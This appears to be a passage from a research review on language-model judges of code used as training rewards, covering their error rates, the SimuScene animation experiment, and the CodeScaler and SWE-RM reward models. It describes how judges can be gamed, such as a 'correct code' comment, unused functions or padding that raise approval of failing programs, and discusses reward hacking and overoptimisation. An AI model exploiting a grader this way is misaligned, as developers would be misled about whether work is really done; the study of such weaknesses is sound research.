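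Bayer and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They gave 14 models 500 tasks built from C programs, each with a question about one property, such as whether the program always finishes or ever writes outside its own memory. The property held in half of the tasks. In one run, the models made 1,069 false acceptances, passing programs that violated the property, and 148 false rejections.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the false acceptances. It attributed 44% to missed edge cases and another 27% to judges that found the bug and then explained it away. For example, Devstral 2 identified a 41-byte write into a 40-byte structure but called it acceptable because the extra byte was still on the stack, a region of memory the program was already using. Opus 4.7 was itself one of the 14 models under test, and the researchers checked only some of the responses by hand.

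### Why the errors go in different directions

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on solutions people submitted to a beginners' programming contest. They used 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the other three studies.

| Study | Judge | Programs | False acceptance | False rejection |
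|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Java functions | 50% | 28% |
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Python functions | 35% | 54% |
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o | HumanEval | 2% | 26% |
| Jin and Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 7% | 59% |
| Moon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Python contest entries | 37% | 15% |
| Bayer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | C programs | 16% | 5% |
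| Bayer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | C programs | 8% | 2% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each appear in two studies, strict in one and lenient in the other. Calling a model strict or lenient therefore means little without saying what it judged and how.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge deciding whether code meets a loosely worded description can always find something to object to, so poor reasoning would lead it to reject correct programs. A judge deciding whether a program can ever break one precise rule must look for an input that breaks it and passes the program if it finds none, so poor reasoning would lead it to accept faulty programs.

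For GPT-4o, the origin of the bugs may matter more. Jin and Chen's buggy HumanEval solutions contain planted faults, while the contest entries contain mistakes that people made. Crupi and colleagues have evidence on this from a single set of functions. They used an automatic tool to plant one small fault in each of 332 working functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions, but GPT-4-turbo had approved half of the Java functions that failed without a planted fault. A test with planted bugs can therefore make a judge look much safer than it would be with a policy's own mistakes.

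The wording of the prompt can also change the balance between false rejections and false acceptances. When Jin and Chen asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program, GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP rose from 184 to 451, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. Most of the other judges also became stricter, though asking Mistral Small for an explanation raised its false acceptances on HumanEval from 6.7% to 14.6%. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts and found only minor differences. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) sums up earlier work on code judges as finding that their decisions depend on the model, task format and prompt design.

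Stronger judges make fewer errors of both kinds, but a larger model isn't always a stronger judge. In the study by Bayer and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B caught 84% of the violations, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, caught 50%. GPT-OSS 20B passed 85% of the sound programs and Mistral Large 3 passed 98%, so Mistral Large 3 would have ranked higher on a test set made up mainly of sound programs.

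Even if a judge's two error rates stay the same, the share of failing programs determines which error is more common. Given 100 programs of which 90 work, a judge with GPT-4-turbo's rates for Java falsely rejects about 25 and falsely accepts 5. If only 10 work, it falsely rejects about 3 and falsely accepts 45, so only about one in seven of the programs it approves works. A policy learning a hard task starts out in the second situation.

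### Programs that do not parse

Few of these studies provide much information about the simplest failure, a program that Python or a compiler rejects before it runs. Moon and colleagues left such programs out because they considered compilation errors trivial to identify. That is true for a compiler, but their experiment doesn't test whether it is for a language model. Jin and Chen built their buggy MBPP solutions to be syntactically complete, and in their longest prompt they told the judge to ignore indentation errors, which can stop a whole Python file from running.

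Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*, treated these programs as a separate category. They ran Python programs written by 16 models and kept 1,860 of them. In the easiest version of the test, a judge decides whether a program is correct, fails to compile (meaning it fails Python's syntax check), or has some other error. About 81% of the programs had some other error, and the rest were split almost evenly between correct programs and those that failed to compile.

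The models tested were the leading ones of 2024, and most of them did poorly. GPT-4o chose the right answer for 84.3% of the programs, but always answering "some other error" would have scored 81.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.1%, although it did better than GPT-4o on a measure that gives the three categories equal weight (50.8 out of 100, against 38.2). Both scores combine the categories, so neither shows how often a judge approves a program that doesn't parse.

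*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers. The judge has to pick the good answer from a pair with one good and one bad answer. In the two tasks that involve programs, "bad" means failing at least one test, so a program with a missing bracket counts the same as one that fails on a single rare input. The answers came from strong models of 2025, whose errors are often subtle.

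Picking the better of two answers gives no false acceptance rate, because the judge never accepts or rejects either answer. If a policy writes eight programs that all crash, the judge can still rank them, and a reward based on that ranking would favour some crashing programs over others. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when comparing two answers than when scoring them one at a time. But swapping the order of the two answers could change their accuracy substantially.

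### Predicting what code does

A judge could avoid many of these errors if it could work out a program's output by reading the code. Bayer and colleagues report that current models score close to the maximum on tests of code understanding in higher-level languages but are less reliable in C, where they must track memory and pointers. According to Paul and colleagues, models trained to stand in for execution do noticeably worse in less common programming languages.

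A judge that predicts the output for single inputs very accurately can still judge whole programs poorly. Suppose a judge predicts a working program's output correctly for 98% of inputs, its errors are independent, and it rejects the program whenever a prediction differs from the required output. If it checks 20 inputs, it will wrongly reject about a third of working programs. Checking fewer inputs reduces these rejections but makes the judge more likely to miss the one input on which a broken program fails.

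Longer programs are harder for the models to follow. Qwen3-32B caught 90% of the violations in C programs of up to 25 lines, but only 32% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 92% overall and 78% in the longer programs. These tests did not use the models' extended reasoning mode. When Bayer and colleagues turned it on, Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 87%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve.

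Training on records of what programs do can improve a judge. Bayer and colleagues ran open-source C code through a symbolic execution tool, which explores many possible inputs at once and records the conditions under which something goes wrong. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 of these records, each showing a proven bug. With reasoning switched on, the share of violations the model caught rose from 48% to 67%. It also improved on kinds of violation that the tool does not check for. When trained on the same C files without the records, the model caught fewer violations than it had before training, so the benefit did not come from seeing more code.

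The model also passed only 78% of sound programs, down from 85% before the training. The researchers attribute this to replies that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. In a training run, a developer would have to decide what reward to give when the judge doesn't finish.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their judges on test results instead. Guessing would pick the one correct program from their lists about 32% of the time. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model picked correctly 88.0% of the time, the 7-billion model 74.8%, and the 1.5-billion model 49.6%.

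They also tested the judges on programs unlike those in the training data. The largest judge's accuracy fell only slightly, to 83.7%, on programs written by stronger models. It fell to 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, whereas wrong programs in the training data had passed at most half. This could become a problem if a policy improves during training, since its remaining failures may be nearly correct.

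The reasoning budget had a large effect on accuracy. With a quarter of the budget, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% on the standard test. Jiang and colleagues also found reasoning important. Qwen3-8B, a general model that reasons at length, did better than some specially trained judge models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Giving the judge a correct solution can help too. In *CodeJudge* (2024), an early study with older models, scoring methods based on language models consistently did better with a reference solution. When Crupi and colleagues later tried that study's prompt without a reference, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests was weak, at 0.15 for Java and 0.11 for Python on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

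### Changes that leave the program's behaviour alone

Moon and colleagues changed the names, comments or unused parts of programs and asked the judges to assess them again. None of the changes affected what the programs did, so a reliable judge would have given the same verdicts. The table shows how approval rates changed for Python programs.

| Judge | Change | Working programs approved | Failing programs approved |
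|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Comment saying "correct code" | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Comment saying "correct code" | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | Comments describing the wrong task | 84.7% → 60.5% | 36.9% → 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Variables renamed to random letters | 64.2% → 73.0% | 19.3% → 31.0% |
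| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Eight unused functions added | 79.7% → 89.3% | 36.5% → 53.4% |

A two-word comment raised Llama's approval of failing programs by 25 percentage points. It raised approval of working programs by 34 points, so Llama became better at telling the two apart. If every program carried the comment, the reward would still favour working code. But when only some programs carry it, a failing program with the comment has a 41.9% chance of approval, compared with 49.0% for a working program without it. Training with this judge would therefore reward the policy almost as much for adding the comment, which is much easier, as for fixing the program.

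The unused functions had a worse effect, making Gemini more lenient and narrowing the gap between its two approval rates from 43 to 36 points. Some of this may come from a preference for longer code, which the experiment can't separate from a preference for code that looks complex. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges. Long random variable names mostly made judges more lenient, although they make code harder for people to read.

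Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when they saw the full answer, with its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code, so comments do not always harm a judge's performance. The models that wrote those comments were trying to solve the task, so they probably described honestly what the code was meant to do. Rewarding a policy based on the judge's verdict does not give it the same incentive to keep its comments accurate.

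Moon and colleagues also tried a simple form of simulated execution, asking Gemini to write test cases and use them to reach its verdict. The "correct code" comment then raised Gemini's approval of failing programs by 7 points instead of 12. But Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, mostly because it rejected more working ones.

Rewriting code without changing its behaviour can also change a judge's verdict. Crupi and colleagues made small changes of this kind to their 332 approved functions, such as turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions it had previously approved. Some of its rejections of functions with planted bugs may therefore have been caused by the change rather than the bug, which makes its success with those functions less impressive.

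Training on execution results seems to make judges harder to mislead, provided they have a large enough reasoning budget. Venkatkrishna and colleagues edited wrong programs to look better and correct programs to look worse. These edits lowered their largest judge's accuracy from 88.0% to 83.7%. With a quarter of the reasoning budget, its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 58.1%.

### When the set of programs is no longer fixed

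All these experiments used fixed sets of programs, so the judge's verdicts did not affect which programs it saw next. In training, the verdicts change the policy, so f can rise even though the judge stays the same.

As a judge, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 8% of the programs that violated a property, but 22% of those with 101 to 200 lines. If a policy's failing programs grew from short scripts to that length, the false acceptance rate could nearly triple. This could happen without the policy discovering a weakness in the judge, since its programs might grow longer just because it was attempting harder tasks.

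A fixed set also can't contain faults that a policy learns to produce only because the judge rewards them. Moon and colleagues' altered programs show some of the changes that a judge would reward, but the researchers chose those changes themselves. Optimisation could find others that nobody has thought to test, or find none if the policy never happens to produce any.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues call using the judge in training the "gold standard" for evaluating it. They did not do this, because it would have required training a separate policy with each version of the judge. A less demanding test would be to save samples of the policy's programs at intervals during one training run, execute them, and recalculate both error rates each time. That would show whether the judge was becoming less reliable on the programs it was rewarding.

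## An experiment that trained one model with a text-only judge and with a video judge

In *SimuScene*, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with a text-only judge on the physics animations described earlier, and then ran the programs it wrote. They fine-tuned one model and then continued training it in two separate runs, one rewarded by a judge that read the scripts and the other by judges that watched the videos the scripts produced.

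### The task and the two rewards

Each task describes a physical scene in a paragraph, and the model must write a Python script that saves an animation of it. In one scene, a small yellow ball leaves a wooden ramp inside an enclosure, lands on rubber pellets and bounces slightly before settling. SimuScene's *Benchmarking physical simulation via executable code* describes the process as text to code, code to video, and video to judgement. The dataset contains 7,659 scenes covering 52 physics concepts, from friction to the refraction of light. The test set is 334 of these scenes, which people checked by hand.

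Every scene comes with 4 to 12 true-or-false statements, which the paper calls verification questions. One statement for the yellow ball is that its entire motion occurs inside an enclosure. An animation counts as accurate only if every statement is true of it. The statements do not include exact speeds, distances or times, so a ball that falls in the right direction at the wrong speed can still pass.

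For the video reward, the training system runs the script and shows the resulting video to three vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. The models vote on each question, and the script earns 1 if every question gets a majority of "true" votes and 0 otherwise. A script that fails to compile or run automatically earns 0, so this reward also tests whether the code runs. A script that runs but produces no usable video can't earn 1 either.

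For the text-only reward, a language model receives the scene description, the script and the same questions. It also answers two more: "Does the code execute without errors?" and "Does the code generate and save a video?" The reward is 1 if all the answers are "true" and 0 otherwise. Neither added question covers whether the video plays, so a judge could reasonably answer "true" to both for the ball script, whose video doesn't play.

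The comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At first it almost never produced a playable video, so a reward for accurate videos would have taught it almost nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO with 32 scenes per step and eight scripts per scene, or 38,400 scripts in a full run.

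### Results after training

The first version of the paper gives these results for the 7B model. Each figure is a percentage of all the scripts the model wrote for the test scenes, with eight attempts per scene.

| Version of the model | Script runs | Video renders | Video plays | Video is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 93.8 | 87.1 | 30.0 | 4.4 |
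| Then trained with the text-only judge | 98.6 | 94.9 | 45.4 | 7.7 |
| Then trained with the video judges | 99.1 | 98.1 | 81.5 | 11.1 |

Training with the text-only judge improved the model at every stage. The share of playable videos rose by half and the share of accurate ones by three-quarters, although the judge had no access to the videos. So this run didn't end in overoptimisation, in the sense of true performance finishing lower than it started.

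Training with the video judges gave better results, and nearly all of the advantage was in how many videos played. The two trained models differed by 36.1 percentage points on that measure, but by only 0.5 points in how many scripts ran and 3.2 points in how many rendered a video. After training with the text-only judge, about half of all scripts ran and rendered a video file that would not play. The ball script fails in much the same way.

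This difference didn't show in the rewards. Both rose steadily during training, and the text-only reward was at least as high as the video reward, so a developer who compared only the two curves would have had no reason to prefer the video judges. The curves aren't really comparable, however, because each judge applies its own standard, and a lenient judge gives the same scripts a higher reward than a strict one does.

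The model trained with video judges also had an advantage in the final test because the test resembled its training reward. In both, a script had to produce a video for which a vision-language model answered "true" to every question. Wang and colleagues used a different model for the test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the policy could not simply have learned that judge's tendencies. But one of the three training judges, Qwen3-VL, is a newer model from the same family.

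### Agreement with human viewers

Wang and colleagues also compared both kinds of judge with human annotators on a fixed set of scripts by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model. Here Qwen2.5-VL-72B served as both judges, assessing each response once from the video and once from the code. The table counts a response as correct if the annotators found that the video satisfied all the questions.

| | Text-only judge | Video judge |
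|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 266 | 613 |
| False acceptances | 162 | 108 |
| False rejections | 499 | 152 |
| Correct refusals | 1,209 | 1,263 |
| Agreement with people | 69.1% | 87.8% |

Precision, the share of a judge's approvals that are correct, was 62.1% for the text-only judge (266 of 428) and 85.0% for the video judge (613 of 721). The gap was wider for recall, the share of correct responses that a judge approves. The text-only judge approved 34.8% of the 765 correct responses, and the video judge approved 80.1%.

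The text-only judge agreed with people 69.1% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more than a judge that rejected every response would have. People rejected 1,371 of the 2,136 responses, so such a judge would have agreed with them 64.2% of the time.

In explaining the training results, Wang and colleagues stress the text-only judge's "optimistic false positives", or false acceptances. But in this comparison the judge made three times as many false rejections as false acceptances. This may be partly because every answer must be "true" for a response to be approved. With eight questions about the scene and the two added ones, a judge that answered each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would approve only about 35% of correct responses (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), which is almost exactly the recall the researchers measured.

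The added questions could only make this worse for the correct responses in the table. All of them had produced a video that people could watch, so every "false" to "Does the code execute without errors?" was a mistake, and each one made the overall verdict a rejection.

The emphasis on false acceptances makes more sense for the policy in training, because most of its scripts were wrong. About 36% of the responses in the table were correct, compared with 7.7% of those from the 7B model after training with the text-only judge. If the judge's approval rates in the table, 34.8% for correct responses and 11.8% for incorrect ones, also applied to the 7B model, then out of 1,000 scripts the judge would approve about 27 of the 77 correct ones and about 109 of the 923 incorrect ones. By the expected-reward formula, about four-fifths of the reward would go to scripts that failed the task, even though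 this judge is much more likely to reject a correct script than to accept an incorrect one.

That estimate uses rates from a selected subset of another model's scripts. Eight responses to each of 334 scenes make 2,672, but the table contains only 2,136. The other 536 almost certainly had no playable video, because DeepSeek-R1-0528 produced a playable video in 79.9% of its attempts, and 2,136 is 79.9% of 2,672.

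The table therefore can't show how often a text-only judge approves a script that produces nothing to watch, the failure that distinguished the two training runs. If the judge had rejected all 536 missing responses, its false acceptance rate would have been 8.5%. If it had approved them all, the rate would have been 36.6% and its precision would have fallen to 27.6%. False acceptances would have outnumbered false rejections if it had approved at least 338 of them (63%).

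The counts also don't fully match the main benchmark results. The video judge's 721 approvals are 27.0% of all 2,672 responses, but the benchmark gives DeepSeek-R1-0528 an accuracy of 21.5% with the same vision model as judge. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between the two judges, since both columns of the agreement table cover the same 765 correct and 1,371 incorrect responses.

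Wang and colleagues examined cases where the video judge disagreed with people. In 36% of them, it matched objects in the video to the wrong objects in the description, and in another 35% it misjudged how something moved. In one case, the annotator saw a plate in the video but the judge didn't detect one. These are errors in interpreting the video, and none of them would lead the judge to approve a file that doesn't open.

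### Two explanations for the gap

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the video judges' advantage. First, the video shows the motion, which a text-only judge has to infer from the code. Second, the video reward is zero for any script that fails to compile or run, while a text-only judge may approve code that looks valid but renders nothing.

Taken literally, the second explanation accounts for very little. A gate that checked only whether scripts ran without errors would have stopped 6.2% of the model's scripts at the start of training with the text-only judge and 1.4% at the end. A gate that required a rendered video would have stopped 5.1% at the end. But 54.6% of the scripts at the end left no playable video, down from 70% at the start. If a gate explains the result, it must be one that requires a playable file, and the video reward has that requirement built in.

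If the first explanation is right, the model trained with video judges should also show the scene better when its videos play. This didn't happen with the 7B model. After training with the text-only judge, 17.0% of its playable videos were accurate (7.7 out of 45.4). After training with the video judges, 13.6% were, slightly below the 14.7% before either run. The model trained with video judges was therefore more accurate overall only because more of its videos played.

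This comparison could be unfair to the video judges. The model trained with them produced a playable video for many more attempts, and the additional videos may have shown harder scenes. A fairer test would compare accuracy only on scenes where both models produced a playable video, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The paper does compare stages of training in this way for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only the responses for which the original, fine-tuned and fully trained versions had all produced playable videos. Among these, accuracy rose from about 24% after fine-tuning to about 44% after training with the video judges, so for this model the video reward improved the content of the animations as well. The same selection for the 7B model left 0.04% of responses, or about one script. The paper reports no run of the larger model with a text-only judge, so it is unclear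 whether such a judge would have produced the same improvement.

A plausible explanation for the 7B result is that whether a video file plays often depends on a few lines of code that are much the same in every script, whether the scene shows a pendulum or a lens. These lines set the frame size, choose the format and close the file. Every script the video judges approve gets these lines right, while roughly three-quarters of the scripts they reject at the start of training produce no playable video. Training therefore keeps reinforcing working versions of the same lines. If a text-only judge approves scripts with little regard to whether those lines work, this reinforcement is much weaker. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by checking which lines changed.

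The two rewards differed in other ways too. The video reward combined the votes of three models, which can cancel out some individual mistakes, while the text-only reward came from one model. The text-only judge also had to answer "true" to two more questions. No run combined a text-only judge with an execution gate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of watching the video from the effect of requiring one.

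The researchers' training software adds another uncertainty. AgentFly's *SimuScene Setup* gives a recipe for this task with a staged reward. A response earns 0.04 if it contains Python code, another 0.06 if the code runs, and another 0.10 if it saves a video file that OpenCV can open. The remaining 0.80 depends on the share of questions that the vision-language models answer "true", averaged over the models.

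The difference matters a great deal under GRPO. Suppose that eight scripts all run, three of them save a video that opens, and none of the videos satisfies any question. The paper's all-or-nothing reward gives eight zeros, so the policy learns nothing. The staged reward gives 0.20 to those three scripts and 0.10 to the other five. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this small difference produces advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, about as large as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

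Groups without a single accurate video must have been common early in training. The fine-tuned 7B model's Pass@8 on the test scenes was 18.3%, so for more than four-fifths of the scenes, none of its eight attempts produced an accurate video. A staged reward would still have rewarded playable files in those groups. The paper says its main results came from the all-or-nothing reward, and AgentFly doesn't say that its recipe produced them. If that recipe did produce them, rewarding files directly for opening would explain at least part of the gap in playable videos.

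Wang and colleagues also tried a third reward that used the video judges but based the score on the fraction of questions answered "true" instead of requiring all of them to be. They report that both video rewards led to better final performance than the text-only judge. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore less likely to explain the video judges' advantage, though both video rewards still gave zero to scripts that failed to run.

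### Repeats, human checks and evidence of exploitation

The paper reports one result for each reward and does not report how results vary between random seeds, the starting numbers that determine which scripts a policy writes during training. A second run with the same judge could therefore have produced a somewhat different result.

The limited number of test scenes is a smaller concern, at least for playability. In the worst case, where all eight attempts at a scene succeed or fail together, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 3.5 percentage points for playable videos. The measured difference was more than ten times that. For accuracy, the difference was 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points in the worst case and 0.8 points if the attempts were independent. The lead in accuracy is therefore less certain than the lead in playable videos,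 even before allowing for variation between training runs.

Human annotators spent about 30 hours watching the 7B model's results at each of three stages: the original model, the fine-tuned one and the one trained with video judges. They passed 0.0%, 6.1% and 15.8% of the responses, while the vision model used as the test judge passed 0.0%, 4.4% and 11.1%. People could therefore see the improvement from the video reward, and the test judge was stricter than they were. This is good evidence that the policy had not merely learned to produce results that vision models pass.

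Wang and colleagues also report that the annotators and the test judge agreed on 100%, 88.2% and 88.7% of cases at the three stages. These agreement rates can't cover all responses. After fine-tuning, the annotators passed 6.1% of responses and the judge passed 4.4%, so they could have disagreed on at most 10.5%, which is less than the 11.8% implied by the reported agreement rate. The agreement rates probably cover only playable videos, in which case the perfect agreement for the original model is based on about five videos.

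The paper reports no human check of the model trained with the text-only judge, so its 7.7% accuracy is based only on the test judge's ratings. At both other stages where any videos passed, people passed about 1.4 times as many as the judge did. The same ratio would give this model about 11%, but nobody has checked whether it holds here. The playable rate doesn't have this problem because measuring it doesn't require judging what the video shows.

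It is harder to establish whether the policy exploited the text-only judge. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that such judges "can be exploited". In the later version, they wrote only that the judges "may overestimate" code that looks valid but doesn't render. The later wording is closer to the evidence. A judge can overestimate scripts in any set of programs, but exploitation would require the policy to have moved towards scripts that the judge wrongly approves. During training, the share of scripts without a playable video fell from 70.0% to 54.6%.

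A fall in that share doesn't rule out exploitation. The remaining failures could have become more convincing to the judge, raising its false acceptance rate even as more scripts worked. The published results give runtime behaviour for the text-only run only at the end, so they can't show whether this happened, or whether the share of playable videos had peaked earlier and was already falling.

Some judges approve longer code more often, so a policy might learn to pad its scripts. But under all three rewards, responses became shorter, from around 12,000 tokens to between 6,000 and 9,000. This is weak evidence against padding, because most of a response from this kind of model is usually reasoning before the code, and the scripts themselves could still have grown.

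### The cost of watching

A training step took 296 seconds on average with the text-only judge and 579 seconds with the video judges. The slowest video step, which involved complex scenes, took 1,380 seconds. At these averages, 150 steps take about 12 hours with the text-only judge and 24 hours with the video judges. Each step had 256 scripts, so the video reward added about 1.1 seconds per script, though the system processes many scripts at once.

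In the same 24 hours, a developer could have trained the model for about twice as many steps with the text-only judge. Wang and colleagues did not report such a run, so their comparison shows which reward did better after equal numbers of steps, not after equal training time.

Most of the added time went into rendering the videos and having the vision models watch them. A reward that rendered each video and only checked that it opened would save the time spent on the second step, and it would catch the failure that accounted for most of the gap between the two models. The paper doesn't give separate times for the two steps.

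## Other training experiments with judges that only read

In the animation experiment, a text-only judge improved the policy but did much worse than judges that watched the videos. Text-only judges did better in two other experiments on code. One judge trained a better policy than tests did without ever running a program, and a similar judge improved a reward based on tests. In three experiments on mathematics and ordinary text, policies learned to get high scores from the judge without doing the task.

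### A reward model that did better than tests

The reward model in *CodeScaler*, mentioned earlier as a fast way to pick the best of several finished programs, can also provide a training reward. It reads a problem and a program and returns a number. To make it, the developers trained a policy with GRPO and an execution-based reward on DeepCoder, a collection of about 24,000 programming problems with checked tests. They kept the programs this policy wrote after step 100 and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one, which gave them 52,574 pairs.

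The reward model learned to give the passing program in each pair the higher score. If z₁ and z₂ are the scores of two programs for the same problem, the implied probability that the first is better is

1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to 88%. The developers also added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem. Otherwise a policy might have earned high scores for good code that had nothing to do with the task.

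This formula doesn't guarantee that broken text gets the lowest score, so the developers added two rules. The first sends a response to the reward model only if it contains exactly one block of code and Python's parser accepts that code. The second gives 0 to responses that don't pass these checks and ln(1 + e^z) to the rest, where z is the raw score. Because ln(1 + e^z) is always positive, every response that passes earns more than every response that doesn't. For example, a raw score of −5 becomes 0.007, and 3.77, the average for failing programs in one analysis, becomes 3.79.

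Together, the rules cover only the first stage of an execution gate, checking that the program parses. They do not run the program, so the judge is still text-only, but a program that parses and then crashes on its first line passes the check.

The developers then trained new policies for 250 steps and ran their programs on four sets of test problems. The 8-billion-parameter policy started at 25.0% correct and reached 37.0% with the execution-based reward and 38.6% with the reward model. The 14-billion-parameter policy started at 31.8% and reached 39.1% with the execution-based reward and 43.4% with the reward model. The reward model led by 1.55 points for the smaller policy and 4.23 for the larger one.

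The paper gives one result per setting, and the larger lead may be partly due to a weak comparison run. On MBPP, the easiest of the four sets, the 14-billion-parameter policy trained with tests scored 75.5%, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter one at 76.0%.

The reward model also led by 0.6 to 2.2 points on two collections whose tests came from language models. Those tests can be poor. For one problem that allowed inputs up to 30, the tests only went up to 9, so a program far too slow for the larger inputs passed. A reward model trained on good tests can be more reliable than bad tests.

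The developers attribute the lead to the reward model's finer scores. When all eight programs in a group fail, the policy learns nothing from tests, but the reward model still ranks the programs. This explanation is plausible, but the developers did not check it, for example by rounding the scores to 0 or 1.

The reward model lets developers train on problems that have no tests. Adding 20,000 of these problems to DeepCoder brought the smaller policy to 39.6%, one percentage point more than training on DeepCoder alone. Developers still need to run code to build the reward model, since its training pairs came from a full training run with tests.

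### Training without the safeguards

The developers tested the two rules on SkyworkRM, the general-purpose reward model they had started from. With SkyworkRM alone, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 29.3%. Adding the rules raised this by about 2.7 points to 32.0%, and then replacing SkyworkRM with the new reward model raised it by about 6.6 points to 38.6%. The developers did not train a policy with the new reward model and no safeguards.

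On the larger set of 44,000 problems, training with SkyworkRM collapsed, with responses becoming extremely long and the reward falling rapidly. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have kept its reward high, so this looks like a breakdown of training rather than overoptimisation. With AceCodeRM, an older reward model for code, performance declined throughout the run without a collapse. That would be overoptimisation if the reward was rising.

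With the new reward model and both rules, the share of invalid responses rose to between 30% and 37% early in training, then fell to about 7% for the smaller policy and 1.3% for the larger. The paper therefore shows how many responses contained code that parsed and how many programs passed the tests, but not how many programs ran to the end.

The developers also extended one run from 250 to 650 steps, and both the reward and the share of correct programs kept rising. The reward model nevertheless has a weakness that a policy could exploit. The failing programs it ranked first in their groups were on average 28% longer than the passing programs it ranked first. In one example, a correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.9 and a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.5.

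### Choosing well and training well

A reward model that is good at picking the best of several finished programs isn't necessarily good for training. The table gives both results for each reward model in *CodeScaler*, as average percentages over the four sets of problems. The middle column shows how often the reward model picked a correct program from eight. The last column shows the 8-billion-parameter policy's score after training.

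| Reward | Best of eight | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | – | 37.0 |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.2 | 38.6 |

The smallest CodeScaler model was the worst at choosing programs, but it trained a better policy than SkyworkRM did, even after the two rules raised SkyworkRM's score to 32.0. One likely reason is that the CodeScaler models had learned from programs written by the same kind of policy they later trained, while a different model wrote the programs for the choosing test.

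*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) investigated this difference for software agents, which fix a reported fault in a real project by reading files, running commands and editing code. Its judge reads the record of an agent's work and the final change to the code, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the fault is fixed. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The judge runs nothing itself, but the record includes the output of the agent's commands, which may include tests, so the judge has some evidence of runtime behaviour that a strictly text-only judge lacks.

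Two early versions of the judge were almost equally good at choosing among finished attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But as training rewards, one produced steady progress and the other led to a collapse. Shum and colleagues used two further measures to look for the cause.

The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Choosing the best of several attempts depends only on which one scores highest, while training uses all the scores. The judge that caused the collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower.

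The second measure is calibration, or how well scores match actual success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at about 0.9 succeed. The researchers sorted scores into ten ranges, measured the gap between the average score and the success rate in each, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more attempts. The resulting error was about three times as large for the judge that caused the collapse.

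It is less clear whether calibration matters separately from AUC. The researchers' mathematical argument uses a simpler training rule, in which the raw score multiplies the update, but they trained with a relative of GRPO. Under that method, the advantages would not change if a judge's scores were all 0.2 too high. Uneven errors would still do harm, but the poorly calibrated judge also had the lower AUC, so the comparison can't separate the effects of calibration and AUC.

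### Four rewards for software agents

The researchers trained their final judge, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts that they had labelled by running tests. They then compared four rewards: tests alone, SWE-RM alone, a hybrid of both, and another judge that was about as good as SWE-RM at choosing among attempts but had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

The hybrid reward adds SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a base of 1 if the change passes the tests, 0 if it fails them, and −0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. A passing attempt therefore earns at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so SWE-RM's score can affect the ranking of attempts with the same test result but can't put a failing attempt above a passing one.

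On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults, the agent fixed 54.8% after training with the hybrid and 51.8% after training with tests alone, with one attempt at each fault. The gain of 3 points, or 15 faults, came from the judge and tests combined, not the judge alone. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, but it is probably smaller because both used the same faults.

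The hybrid also led on four other sets of tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
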